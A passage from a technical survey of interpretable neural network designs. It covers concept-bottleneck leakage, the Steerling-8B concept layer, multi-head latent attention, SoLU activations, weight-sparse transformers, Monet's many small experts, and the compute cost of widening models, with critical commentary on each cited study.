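Networks leak because leakage lowers the training loss, especially if the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatments from the properties of a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may encode this information in its value for tumour grade. In their experiments, removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model.

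The most reliable remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 and train the two parts separately. This prevents leakage by design, but the network cannot then make up for missing concepts. A classifier given the true attributes identified 100% of birds with the full list, but only 84% with part of the list removed. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) instead penalises each unit for carrying any information beyond its own concept. *Chat-CBM* (2025) passes the concepts as words to a language model, which also prevents leakage but has the same difficulty with incomplete lists.

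Another approach gives each concept a vector instead of a single number. The wider layer recovers accuracy but is harder to inspect, because the extra dimensions provide more room for leakage. Such networks identify birds about as well after losing up to 90% of their concepts, so their accuracy can't depend much on what the concepts are supposed to mean.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is benign. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck is often too inaccurate to use, and a leaky network can still respond well to corrections if its training includes them. This is a good argument that leaky networks can be useful. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete list, even a network without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for a strict bottleneck,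 which becomes less accurate but still predicts only from the listed concepts. Leakage makes a network harder to inspect because it stores information under the name of something else. A separate, clearly marked channel would be better for any unnamed information the network needs.

### A concept layer in a language model

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has such a channel. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained it at the company Guide Labs with more than 33,000 named concepts, after using another model to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. (It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of always writing from left to right.)

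The concept layer sits between the last transformer block and the output. It rewrites the final stream vector as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The vector k is the sum of the directions of the named concepts, each multiplied by its activation. The vector u is the corresponding sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns during training, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the score of every possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from individual concepts and from ε. After later changes, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

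The training loss has four terms. They reward the model for predicting the text, for predicting which named concepts occur in each passage, for using the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones miss, and for keeping the two groups uncorrelated.

Despite its name, this bottleneck is wide. It has about 130,000 concepts, while the stream of a model this size typically has a few thousand dimensions. That many concept directions must overlap, so adding one can also raise the scores of tokens that belong to other concepts. Madsen and colleagues write that the layer sidesteps superposition because each concept has its own learned direction, but having separate directions doesn't prevent this overlap. The layer is readable because the directions are known, many have labels, and few are active at once.

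Concepts account for about 88% of the size of the output scores, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. Removing ε would have raised it to 100%, but when Madsen and colleagues tried this, the model lost too much capability, so they kept ε.

Their four interpretability metrics don't test for leakage, even though the concept activations are continuous. To prevent leakage, the researchers at first replaced the model's concept predictions with the labels at least half the time during training, but they later phased this out. Labels also didn't guarantee that the model would respond to its concepts. After the main training run, about a third of concepts, mainly less common ones, stayed inactive even when the researchers added those concepts' directions to the stream. Additional training on this task improved the results.

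It is hard to determine how much this design reduces capability. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train. The gap is larger after instruction tuning, when Steerling scores 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five other models. The models also differ in data and training methods, and a poorly chosen masking schedule damaged Steerling's main training run.

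Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and conclude that the performance lost by adding it doesn't grow with scale. However, the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million parameters and 4% in Steerling-8B, so the small models are a poor guide to its effect on a large one. Comparing Steerling-8B with a version trained without the layer would measure that effect directly.

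The layer also explains only the last step of the computation. It shows which concepts raised a token's score, but not how the earlier transformer blocks computed which concepts were present.

### Narrow channels for efficiency

An attention head in Llama 3.1 8B multiplies the source token's stream vector by a matrix V, which reduces it from 4,096 numbers to 128. A matrix O then turns the result back into 4,096 numbers. The combined matrix OV has rank at most 128, so the head can copy information from at most 128 independent directions of the stream.

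V and O affect what the head writes only through their product OV. Replacing V with RV and O with OR⁻¹, where R is a rotation, leaves this product unchanged, so the axes of the head's 128-dimensional space are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, adds another narrow layer to save memory. When a transformer generates text, each head needs a key and a value for every earlier token. The key determines how much attention the token receives, and the value is the information that the head copies. With 32 heads of dimension 128, the model has to store 8,192 numbers per token in each block. Latent attention stores one short vector c for all the heads and computes the keys and values from it. In the notation of *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026), slightly simplified:

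c = Dh, keys = Kc, values = Vc

where h is the input to the attention layer and D is a matrix that compresses it. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) describes a version in which c has 512 numbers and a separate key for the token's position has 64. That makes 576 numbers instead of 8,192, a 14-fold saving.

The dimensions of c are just as arbitrary as those inside a head. The matrices that expand c can be merged into the neighbouring weights, as *TransMLA* (2025) describes, and those weights could absorb a rotation of c in the same way. Other ways of compressing the cache don't give the dimensions meaning either. *AttSVD* (2026) chooses new directions for each prompt, which show how a head uses its context geometrically but not what it attends to.

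The narrow channel does make it clear where to look, though not what its 576 numbers mean. Everything that later tokens receive from an earlier one through a latent attention layer has to pass through those numbers.

Direct evidence on whether this compression makes features harder to find comes from one small model. For *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a transformer with 114 million parameters, a residual width of 512 and a compressed vector of 128 numbers. They then trained linear probes on both. In layer 12, the accuracies were:

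| Property | Compressed vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token refers to a character in the story | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position in the text (16 ranges) | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

Compression makes most of these properties harder to read with a probe, but not the first. The first result may be less impressive than it looks. If only one token in twenty referred to a character, a probe that always output "no" would score 95%. The compressed vector retains some information about position, since 21.7% is more than three times the 6.25% that guessing would give. S and colleagues conclude instead that the vector discards position.

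Latent attention doesn't replace the residual stream, so an inspector can still look there for whatever the probes miss in the compressed vector. The experiment didn't test whether single dimensions have meanings, and it didn't compare the model with one that uses standard attention.

S and colleagues found that the model's five induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, are all in the same layer. They suggest that the shared vector encourages this. If so, compression could make some circuits easier to locate, but they can't establish this from a single training run without a comparison model.

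### "Bottlenecks" in state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba have a more severe bottleneck than transformers because they compress all earlier text into a hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer's cache grows with the text. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for places where this compression might limit performance.

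However, their bottlenecks are not narrow layers. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, they divided each layer's parameters into components and used an entropy to measure how evenly the layer's work was spread over them. The entropy peaked in layer 20, where they selected 668 of 768 "subspaces" (apparently single dimensions) because their activations varied strongly with the input. They then multiplied the activations of 435 of these by five and of another 155 by two. The same method raised performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks.

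This supports the view that layer 20 matters and that scaling its activations can help. The model's output also changed far more when Mohan and colleagues removed layer 20 than when they removed the layer before or after it. The evidence for a bottleneck is weaker, because high entropy normally means that work is spread over many components rather than a few, and 668 out of 768 is not a small subset.

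Some of the paper's results are also difficult to reconcile. Its largest reported gain, 17.5%, is on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. But in a comparison of steering targets on the same benchmark, the chosen target scored 72.5%, the same as the unmodified model, and the other targets scored lower.

Mohan and colleagues also redesigned Mamba to avoid the bottleneck, which raised the small model's average on one long-context benchmark from 72.6% to 81.7%. They changed seven things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. None of the experiments tested whether people could interpret the dimensions that were scaled, so they provide little evidence about interpretability.

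### The same width with and without labels

The best evidence that labels matter more than width comes from a control in Koh and colleagues' experiments. Their standard bird classifier had a 112-unit layer, the same width as the concept bottleneck, but was trained without concept labels. Linear probes on this network got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. On x-rays, the typical concept error was 0.68 with probes and about 0.53 with the bottleneck. The probes could combine many units, so reading the standard network's units one at a time would probably have been even less accurate.

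In a concept bottleneck, rotating the layer would make the concept predictions wrong and raise the training loss, even if the rest of the network adjusted to give the same answers. The loss therefore ties each dimension to its concept, but other information can still leak into the layer.

Sparsity can have a similar effect without labels. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes codebook features, a design that restricts a layer to a fixed vocabulary of vectors. The entries are often readable, although nobody chose their meanings in advance. Their directions aren't arbitrary, because mixing the entries by rotation would break the restriction.

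Latent attention has neither constraint, but its compressed vector can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour. After training, one could search for the vector's most readable axes and rotate it to match them. This probably wouldn't separate all the features, because a vector that summarises a token for every head is likely to hold more than 512 of them.

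## Designs that give up capability for readable parts

Labelled concepts and codebooks make single units readable by restricting what a layer can hold. A designer can instead leave that content unrestricted and change the activation function, the weights or the routing of tokens so that spreading a feature over many units raises the training loss. If networks mix features because mixing improves performance, such a change should either lower performance or move the mixing elsewhere.

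### Making neurons compete

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a new activation function called SoLU. Ordinary activation functions treat each neuron separately, but SoLU makes each neuron's output depend on all the others in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, and SoLU multiplies each input by its share. The shares grow exponentially with the inputs, so strong neurons suppress weak ones:

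SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02)

SoLU(2, 2, 2, 2) = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

SoLU reduces the length of the second input from 4 to 1. If the same signal were on a single neuron, as (4, 0, 0, 0), its length would fall only to 3.8. SoLU therefore favors giving a feature its own neuron.

Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary transformers at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (50 billion parameters). At each size, evaluators judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They had one to two minutes per neuron to look at about 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

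In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so the largest model may not have benefited. Elhage and colleagues suggest that its neurons represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. They also saw neurons split as models grew. For example, a single neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model became separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters in a larger one.

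The test measures only strong firings, a weakness that matters especially for SoLU because SoLU shrinks weak ones. Elhage and colleagues later added a warning to the paper that one can infer little from clean strong firings about the rest of a neuron's behaviour, at least once researchers start to optimise designs for them. They no longer consider the measure a good guide for choosing architectures.

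### How the mixing may have come back

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function solved this. LayerNorm subtracts the average from a vector of activations and rescales the result to a standard size. With it, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its own size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

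However, LayerNorm can partly undo the effect of SoLU. When a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU shrinks the whole activation vector, and LayerNorm then scales it back up. The feature stays small only if another neuron is strongly active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that some features in their models have their own neurons and dominate when present, while others remain in superposition and take effect when no strong neuron is active.

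To check this, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but it shows a risk in judging activations before LayerNorm, as the evaluators did. Later layers receive the activations after LayerNorm, so someone who inspected only the earlier ones could think the layer was easy to interpret and miss features that the network uses.

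Some of the gain in readability came from the extra LayerNorm, not from competition between neurons. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

Elhage and colleagues regard these results as moderate evidence for superposition, because performance fell when it became difficult for features to share neurons and recovered when sharing became possible again. This is suggestive, but LayerNorm may instead have restored performance by fixing the scale of the activations and making training easier, which is why they originally added it.

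### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restrict the connections instead. Each neuron in their models can connect to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, so a feature spread over many dimensions uses up scarce connections.

The models are small transformers in the style of GPT-2, trained on Python code. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They start with a dense model and keep fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because training continues to update it.

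It helps to let only a quarter of the activations be nonzero at most points in the network. It also helps to give the model a dense table of how strongly each token predicts each possible next token, so the sparse weights don't have to store this information. The table also avoids errors like the link from "IN" to "utions", because the connections between tokens don't have to share a narrow stream.

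Weight sparsity also distinguishes the axes of the residual stream from other directions, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero and violate the sparsity constraint. Individual dimensions of the stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels, can therefore have their own meanings.

### Finding the circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

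The parts, or nodes, are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block reads from or writes to a channel of the stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between them. The search gives every node an on-off switch and trains the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average value. The target is a task loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the correct answer.

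A sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since performance collapsed when Gao and colleagues removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact.

Some of this difference may come from the choice of units. The nodes include channels of the residual stream, which are arbitrary axes in a dense model. Arora and colleagues found that using such axes can make circuits much larger. A fairer comparison would analyze the dense model in the units that suit it best. Still, researchers who can read a model in its own units don't have to search for better ones.

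### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. The opening token writes to the residual stream. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that single quotes and double quotes have separate channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it gives the type.
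3. A later attention head uses the detector's signal as its key. The final token therefore attends to the opening quote and ignores the text in between.
4. The head copies the type to the final token. A positive value favours a double quote, and a negative value a single one.

The two neurons and the attention head's key and value channels have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9. A person could inspect all 41, and so might find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Only some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning across all the training data.

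A circuit for counting brackets is a better test of understanding. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding tokens, and treats a high average as deep nesting. It should therefore mistake a long nested list for a short flat one, because two opening brackets among 20 tokens have the same average as one among 10.

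The full model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. The circuit predicted behaviour on new inputs, which is stronger evidence than its small size. But the simplified circuit is an incomplete account. It leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

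Freezing the removed nodes at their averages is also a lenient test. A stricter test gives each removed node the values it has on other, randomly chosen text, so a circuit fails if it depends on those nodes staying constant. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the stricter test much harder to pass. Drori, who trained another pair of sparse and dense models, warned in 2026 that weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful.

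### More width with the same number of weights

At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the loss higher. But when Gao and colleagues made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, they got both smaller circuits and lower loss. The same change also helped Kong and colleagues' small classifiers.

A wider model can do more with the same number of nonzero weights because their positions also carry information. If the number of possible positions grows tenfold, specifying each one's position takes about 3.3 more bits. Each neuron also has fewer connections, which makes it easier to trace.

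Evidence from transformers suggests that extra width can make a model easier to read if the number of connections doesn't grow with it. Widening a layer normally adds connections, because each neuron still has as many as before, or more if the residual stream widens too.

The trade-off also depends on the amount of training. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The improvement with size is also limited, since Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

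The main drawback is that weight-sparse models need far more compute. By the paper's estimate, training and using one takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable capability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights can't use the hardware built for this efficiently. On Nvidia's H100, that hardware does about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

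Some of the waste is avoidable. For example, better training methods could revive the many neurons that the current method leaves dead. But Gao and colleagues expect that models with scattered weights will never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specialised hardware, because moving individual weights around a chip takes extra wiring.

### Linking sparse models to dense ones

If large sparse models are too expensive to train, a small one might still help explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model together with "bridges" to a dense one. Before each attention layer and each MLP, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the other direction. Training rewards accurate translations. It also rewards the sparse model when hybrids, which switch from one model to the other at a bridge, make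 predictions that match the dense model's.

They tested the method on two pairs of 4-layer models that shared the same dense model. In the first, they changed the value of the sparse channel for quotation mark type from double to single and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, which also moved the dense model in the right direction, but less strongly.

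These experiments show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that controls a particular choice, but not that the dense model makes the choice with the same circuit as the sparse model, because many methods can find a direction that steers a model. A better test would be to use the sparse circuit to predict an unexpected failure of the dense model, as the bracket experiment did without a bridge.

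Gao and colleagues propose bridging a frontier model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. That would save compute but require knowing in advance which text matters.

### Reading single weights

A circuit explains what a few weights do in one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether one can say when a single weight matters across all of a model's training text (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026).

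They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. From those places, a language model wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule, for a weight in Gao and colleagues' model, checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

To test a rule, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight. Restoring it only where the rule did not apply could undo at most 25%. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of all positions, since a rule that applies everywhere would be useless. The table gives the percentage of nonzero MLP weights with a successful rule:

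| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which doesn't match these figures.)

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. The share of weights that are readable is six times as high in the sparse model, and the dense model has about 50 times as many weights to read. A single weight usually has less effect in a dense model, which makes any rule harder to verify. But the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects, so smaller effects can't fully explain the difference in readability.

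The rules show when a weight matters but not what effect it has. They also use only nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight that depends on meaning or on something much earlier in the text. In that respect, the percentages are probably too low.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they reach this by counting the weights that are zero. About 99% of the weights in the model from Gao and colleagues are zero and contribute nothing. The model's computation depends entirely on the other 1%, and 85% of those weights have no reliable rule.

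In one of the paper's case studies, a neuron in the same model seems to detect numbers. Its nine nonzero input weights matter for different kinds of numbers, including those with one, two or three digits. The label "numbers" is correct, but looking at the weights also shows how the neuron recognises them.

### Very many small experts

A mixture of experts can have a very wide hidden layer and use only a small part of it for each token. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONET* that standard models have too few experts, so each one has to cover unrelated topics. Their design, Monet, has 262,144 experts in every layer.

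Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory. In PEER, an earlier design, a million experts with one neuron each would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer. Monet instead builds each expert from two parts. With 512 options for each part, there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations, but the layer stores only 1,024 parts. In the simpler of its two versions, and leaving out constant offsets, expert (i, j) computes

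Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx)

where Uᵢ reads from the residual stream, σ is the activation function and Vⱼ writes the result back. The router scores the two kinds of parts separately, and an expert's score is the product of the two. The other version, which performs better, divides each expert's neurons and outputs into two groups.

There are therefore fewer independent units than experts. In the simpler version, 512 experts share each reading part, so they have the same hidden activations and differ only in their scores and in what they write. An expert can have a clear meaning even if neither of its parts does, but understanding how it works still requires understanding parts that each serve 511 other experts.

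Park and colleagues give examples of experts with a clear subject, such as chemical compounds or US states. One responds to "Bay" in place names and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian", so these two experts don't depend only on spelling. Because the examples were selected, they can't show how many experts have such a clear subject.

### Removing a subject from the model

A more systematic test removes all the experts that specialise in one subject. In a version of Monet trained on code, Park and colleagues removed the experts for one programming language at a time. They measured the percentage of problems that the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts:

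| Experts removed | Change in that language (points) | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |

This is good evidence that the router separates the languages. The results for academic subjects are weaker. Removing the experts for one of 14 subjects lowered accuracy in that subject by 0.4 to 5.5 points, with an average of 2.7. Accuracy had little room to fall, because a Monet model of this size scores only about 35% on the benchmark, and guessing gives 25%.

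Park and colleagues ran the same test on a dense model by removing neurons, which did more damage to other subjects than removing Monet's experts did. But they removed about 6% of the neurons for each subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts, so the larger cut may explain some of the extra damage. In OLMoE, a standard mixture of experts, no expert was specialised enough to meet their criterion, which supports the idea that small experts specialise more.

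The experts can also be used to change a model's behaviour. Removing the 4.1% of experts whose use was most closely associated with toxic text lowered the probability of a toxic continuation from 93% to 77% on prompts that invite one, without changing average performance on other tasks. Removing 14.4% lowered the probability to 56% but reduced average performance by about one point.

These tests measure whether groups of experts correspond to subjects, but they don't show that a person could interpret an individual expert. That correspondence is enough to remove a subject from the model, but not to explain how the model answers a question.

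Monet loses a moderate amount of capability. Park and colleagues trained it and a dense model on the same 100 billion tokens. With 4.1 billion parameters, the better version of Monet averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, while a dense model with 3.8 billion averaged 52.0%. With five examples in the prompt, the scores were 55.0% and 56.7%. Judging by how the dense models' scores rise with size, Monet performs about as well as a dense model with 2.6 to 2.9 billion parameters. Monet also scored slightly lower than the dense models at the two smaller sizes.

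### Are expert neurons cleaner?

Another way to use experts is to keep most of the neurons inside each one inactive. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, because wide layers with few active neurons tend to be easier to interpret. Their design, MoE-X, also favours the experts whose activations are sparsest. In tests on chess and ordinary text, they found that MoE-X was easier to interpret than sparse autoencoder features and predicted text better than GPT-2. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this is weak evidence of how MoE-X would compare with a modern dense model.

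Standard mixtures of experts may already have cleaner neurons than dense models. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested this with k-sparse probing, which measures how well a concept can be detected from only k neurons. Detection should work with k = 1 if the concept has its own neuron, and should require a larger k if the concept is spread over many.

Probes that used a single neuron often scored almost perfectly in the experts and did much worse in dense models. The gap was smaller when probes used more neurons, and wider in models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes concepts more likely to have their own neurons.

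The measurements support a weaker conclusion, because some of the cleanness may come from how the router sorts tokens, as it did in inneratom-ai's test. Probing dense and expert neurons with equally narrow sets of tokens would make the experiment more informative.

The probes also test only for concepts that the researchers chose, so they can't show that every neuron has a recognisable concept. A layer could have a good neuron for each chosen concept and still have many neurons that nobody can interpret.

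### What each design gains and costs

| | SoLU with LayerNorm | Weight-sparse transformer | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became readable | Strong firings of single neurons | Circuits for simple Python tasks | Groups of experts for broad subjects |
| Measure | Neurons that a person can label within two minutes | Circuit size at equal pretraining loss | Loss of ability after removing a programming language |
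| Result | 35% → 60% | About 16 times smaller | 9–31 points in that language, 1–2 in others |
| Cost | Almost no performance, but some features may be harder to see | 100–1,000 times the compute | Performs like a dense model about a third smaller |
| Largest tested size | 50 billion parameters, with a much smaller gain | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 4.1 billion parameters (1.4 billion for programming languages) |

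To match a dense model's performance, Monet would have to be roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as large, and SoLU without LayerNorm 1.4 to 2 times as large. If compute grows in proportion to size, both need far less compute than weight sparsity. But researchers can also explain much less with them. The weight-sparse model is the only one of these designs in which researchers have traced a behaviour from input to output through individual weights, and then used the result to predict a failure.

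An interpretability benefit found in small models may not hold in larger ones. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, SoLU looked equally effective in models with 1 to 40 layers but lost most of its benefit at 64 layers. The results up to 40 layers gave no reason to expect this drop. The weight-sparse models are much smaller than the SoLU models that still benefited, so they are a poor guide to how well weight sparsity would work at the scale of a frontier model.

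Gao and colleagues suggest combining weight sparsity with mixtures of experts. The router would skip most of the network, and each expert could keep more of its connections. They expect this to be more efficient, and it might also make it easier to keep unrelated computations from sharing neurons.

Any such comparison should include an ordinary dense model, evaluated with current tools. Elhage and colleagues could label only about a third of ordinary neurons in 2022, but the 2026 audits suggest that most neurons in much newer dense models have one main function. If so, a design that only makes neurons easier to label may add little beyond what better descriptions of ordinary neurons already provide. Weight sparsity has more to add, because labelling every neuron in a dense model would still leave billions of connections between them to explain.

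## What width costs, inside the model or added afterwards

SoLU, weight sparsity and small experts are all meant to make a model easier to interpret for a given amount of compute. Adding width is more direct, and most of the extra compute it requires can be worked out by counting weights.

### Counting the weights

A standard transformer block with a residual width of d and an MLP hidden width of 4d has 12d² weights, or about 201 million when d is 4,096. The attention layer's four d-by-d matrices contribute 4d² of these, and the MLP's two d-by-4d matrices contribute 8d².

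For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. At 16 bits, it also takes up two bytes of memory. For a model with 32 such blocks, different ways of widening cost the following:

| Change | Weights per block | Operations per token in each block | Memory for all the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 201 million | 0.40 billion | 12.9 GB |
| Double the residual stream only | 403 million | 0.81 billion | 25.8 GB |
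| Quadruple the hidden width | 604 million | 1.21 billion | 38.7 GB |
| Double every width | 805 million | 1.61 billion | 51.5 GB |

Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model. It also needs around 16 bytes per weight instead of two, because the optimiser stores gradients and running averages. Developers usually train larger models on more text. If the text grows in proportion to the number of weights, quadrupling the hidden width multiplies training compute by nine, and doubling every width multiplies it by sixteen.

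Widening the residual stream reduces interference but adds many weights. To halve the typical overlap between random directions, the stream must be four times as wide. Each block then has four times as many weights, even if it keeps the same number of neurons and the same number and size of attention heads.

### Why zeros save less than their number suggests

In principle, a wider model needs no more arithmetic if it keeps the same number of nonzero weights. But weight-sparse transformers take 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense ones, largely because of the hardware.

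An H100 is about 16 times as fast on dense blocks of numbers as on individual numbers, so even without memory delays, about 94% of a matrix has to be zero before skipping the zeros saves any time. Delays are common because the activations that the remaining weights multiply are scattered through memory. A GPU reads memory in chunks of 32 bytes, enough for 16 activations, and may use only one activation from each chunk.

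The memory savings are also smaller than they look. The position of each nonzero weight has to be stored too, and it can take as much space as the weight itself. A matrix that is half zeros may then take up no less memory than a full one. Nvidia's chips speed up one regular pattern, with two zeros in every four adjacent weights, but at most by a factor of two.

### Width, depth and capability

A wider model usually predicts text better, so not all of the extra resources it uses go toward readability. The net sacrifice for readability is how much worse the wide model predicts text than the best model that the same resources could have produced.

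With a fixed number of weights, a wider model must have fewer blocks. Doubling every width leaves enough weights for only a quarter as many. This tradeoff strongly affects crowding, because the number of neurons per residual dimension equals the ratio of hidden to residual width times the number of blocks. A model with 32 blocks and a ratio of four has 128 neurons per dimension. Doubling its widths and cutting it to eight blocks reduces this to 32. Quadrupling only the hidden width and cutting the model to about 11 blocks instead raises the number from 128 to about 170.

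On a fixed budget, a shallow, wide model has the least crowded residual stream. But Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, found that the shape with the lowest loss gets deeper relative to its width as the budget grows. They trained small transformers in 152 shapes, with between 0.3 million and 50 million parameters. The best depth was six blocks at the smallest size, 20 at 10 million parameters and 40 at 50 million. In their fit, the best shape for a budget ten times as large has about 2.9 times the depth and 1.9 times the width. If the ratio of hidden to residual width stays the same, it also has about 2.9 times as many neurons per residual dimension.

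I would not apply this fit to large models. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it gives about 330 blocks, ten times as many as Llama 3.1 8B has. Sun and colleagues matched the models' parameters but not their compute, and they say their results are not a training rule for large models. Deep models are also slow to run, because their blocks must run in sequence. However, the fit treats the extra loss as quadratic in the logarithm of depth, so making a model modestly wider and shallower should raise its loss only slightly.

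Sun and colleagues also measured what they call gradient superposition, which is high when a model's output responds strongly to its inputs and many inputs push the output in similar directions. Among models of the same size with at least 10 million parameters, those with less gradient superposition had a lower loss, with correlations of at least 0.95. However, gradient superposition doesn't measure how tangled a model's features are. In one of their toy experiments, always predicting the average scored zero and had a slightly lower loss than the trained network, without representing any features.

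### A wider stream around narrow layers

Two recent designs widen the residual stream without widening the layers. Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance introduced in 2024, keep several copies of the stream, typically four. Before each attention layer or MLP, the model uses learned weights to blend the copies into one vector of the usual width. It then adds the layer's output back to each copy in learned proportions and mixes the copies together. Virtual width networks, from ByteDance in 2025, extend the idea to token embeddings that are wider than the layers.

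Mixing four copies of a 4,096-dimensional stream takes only about 100,000 extra multiplications per layer, compared with 134 million in the MLP. The main overhead is moving four vectors through memory instead of one.

The papers that introduced these designs evaluated them mainly by loss, training speed and benchmark scores, which are little help in judging whether the wider stream is easier to interpret. The structure of hyper-connections suggests that widening the stream makes some connections easier to interpret but not others.

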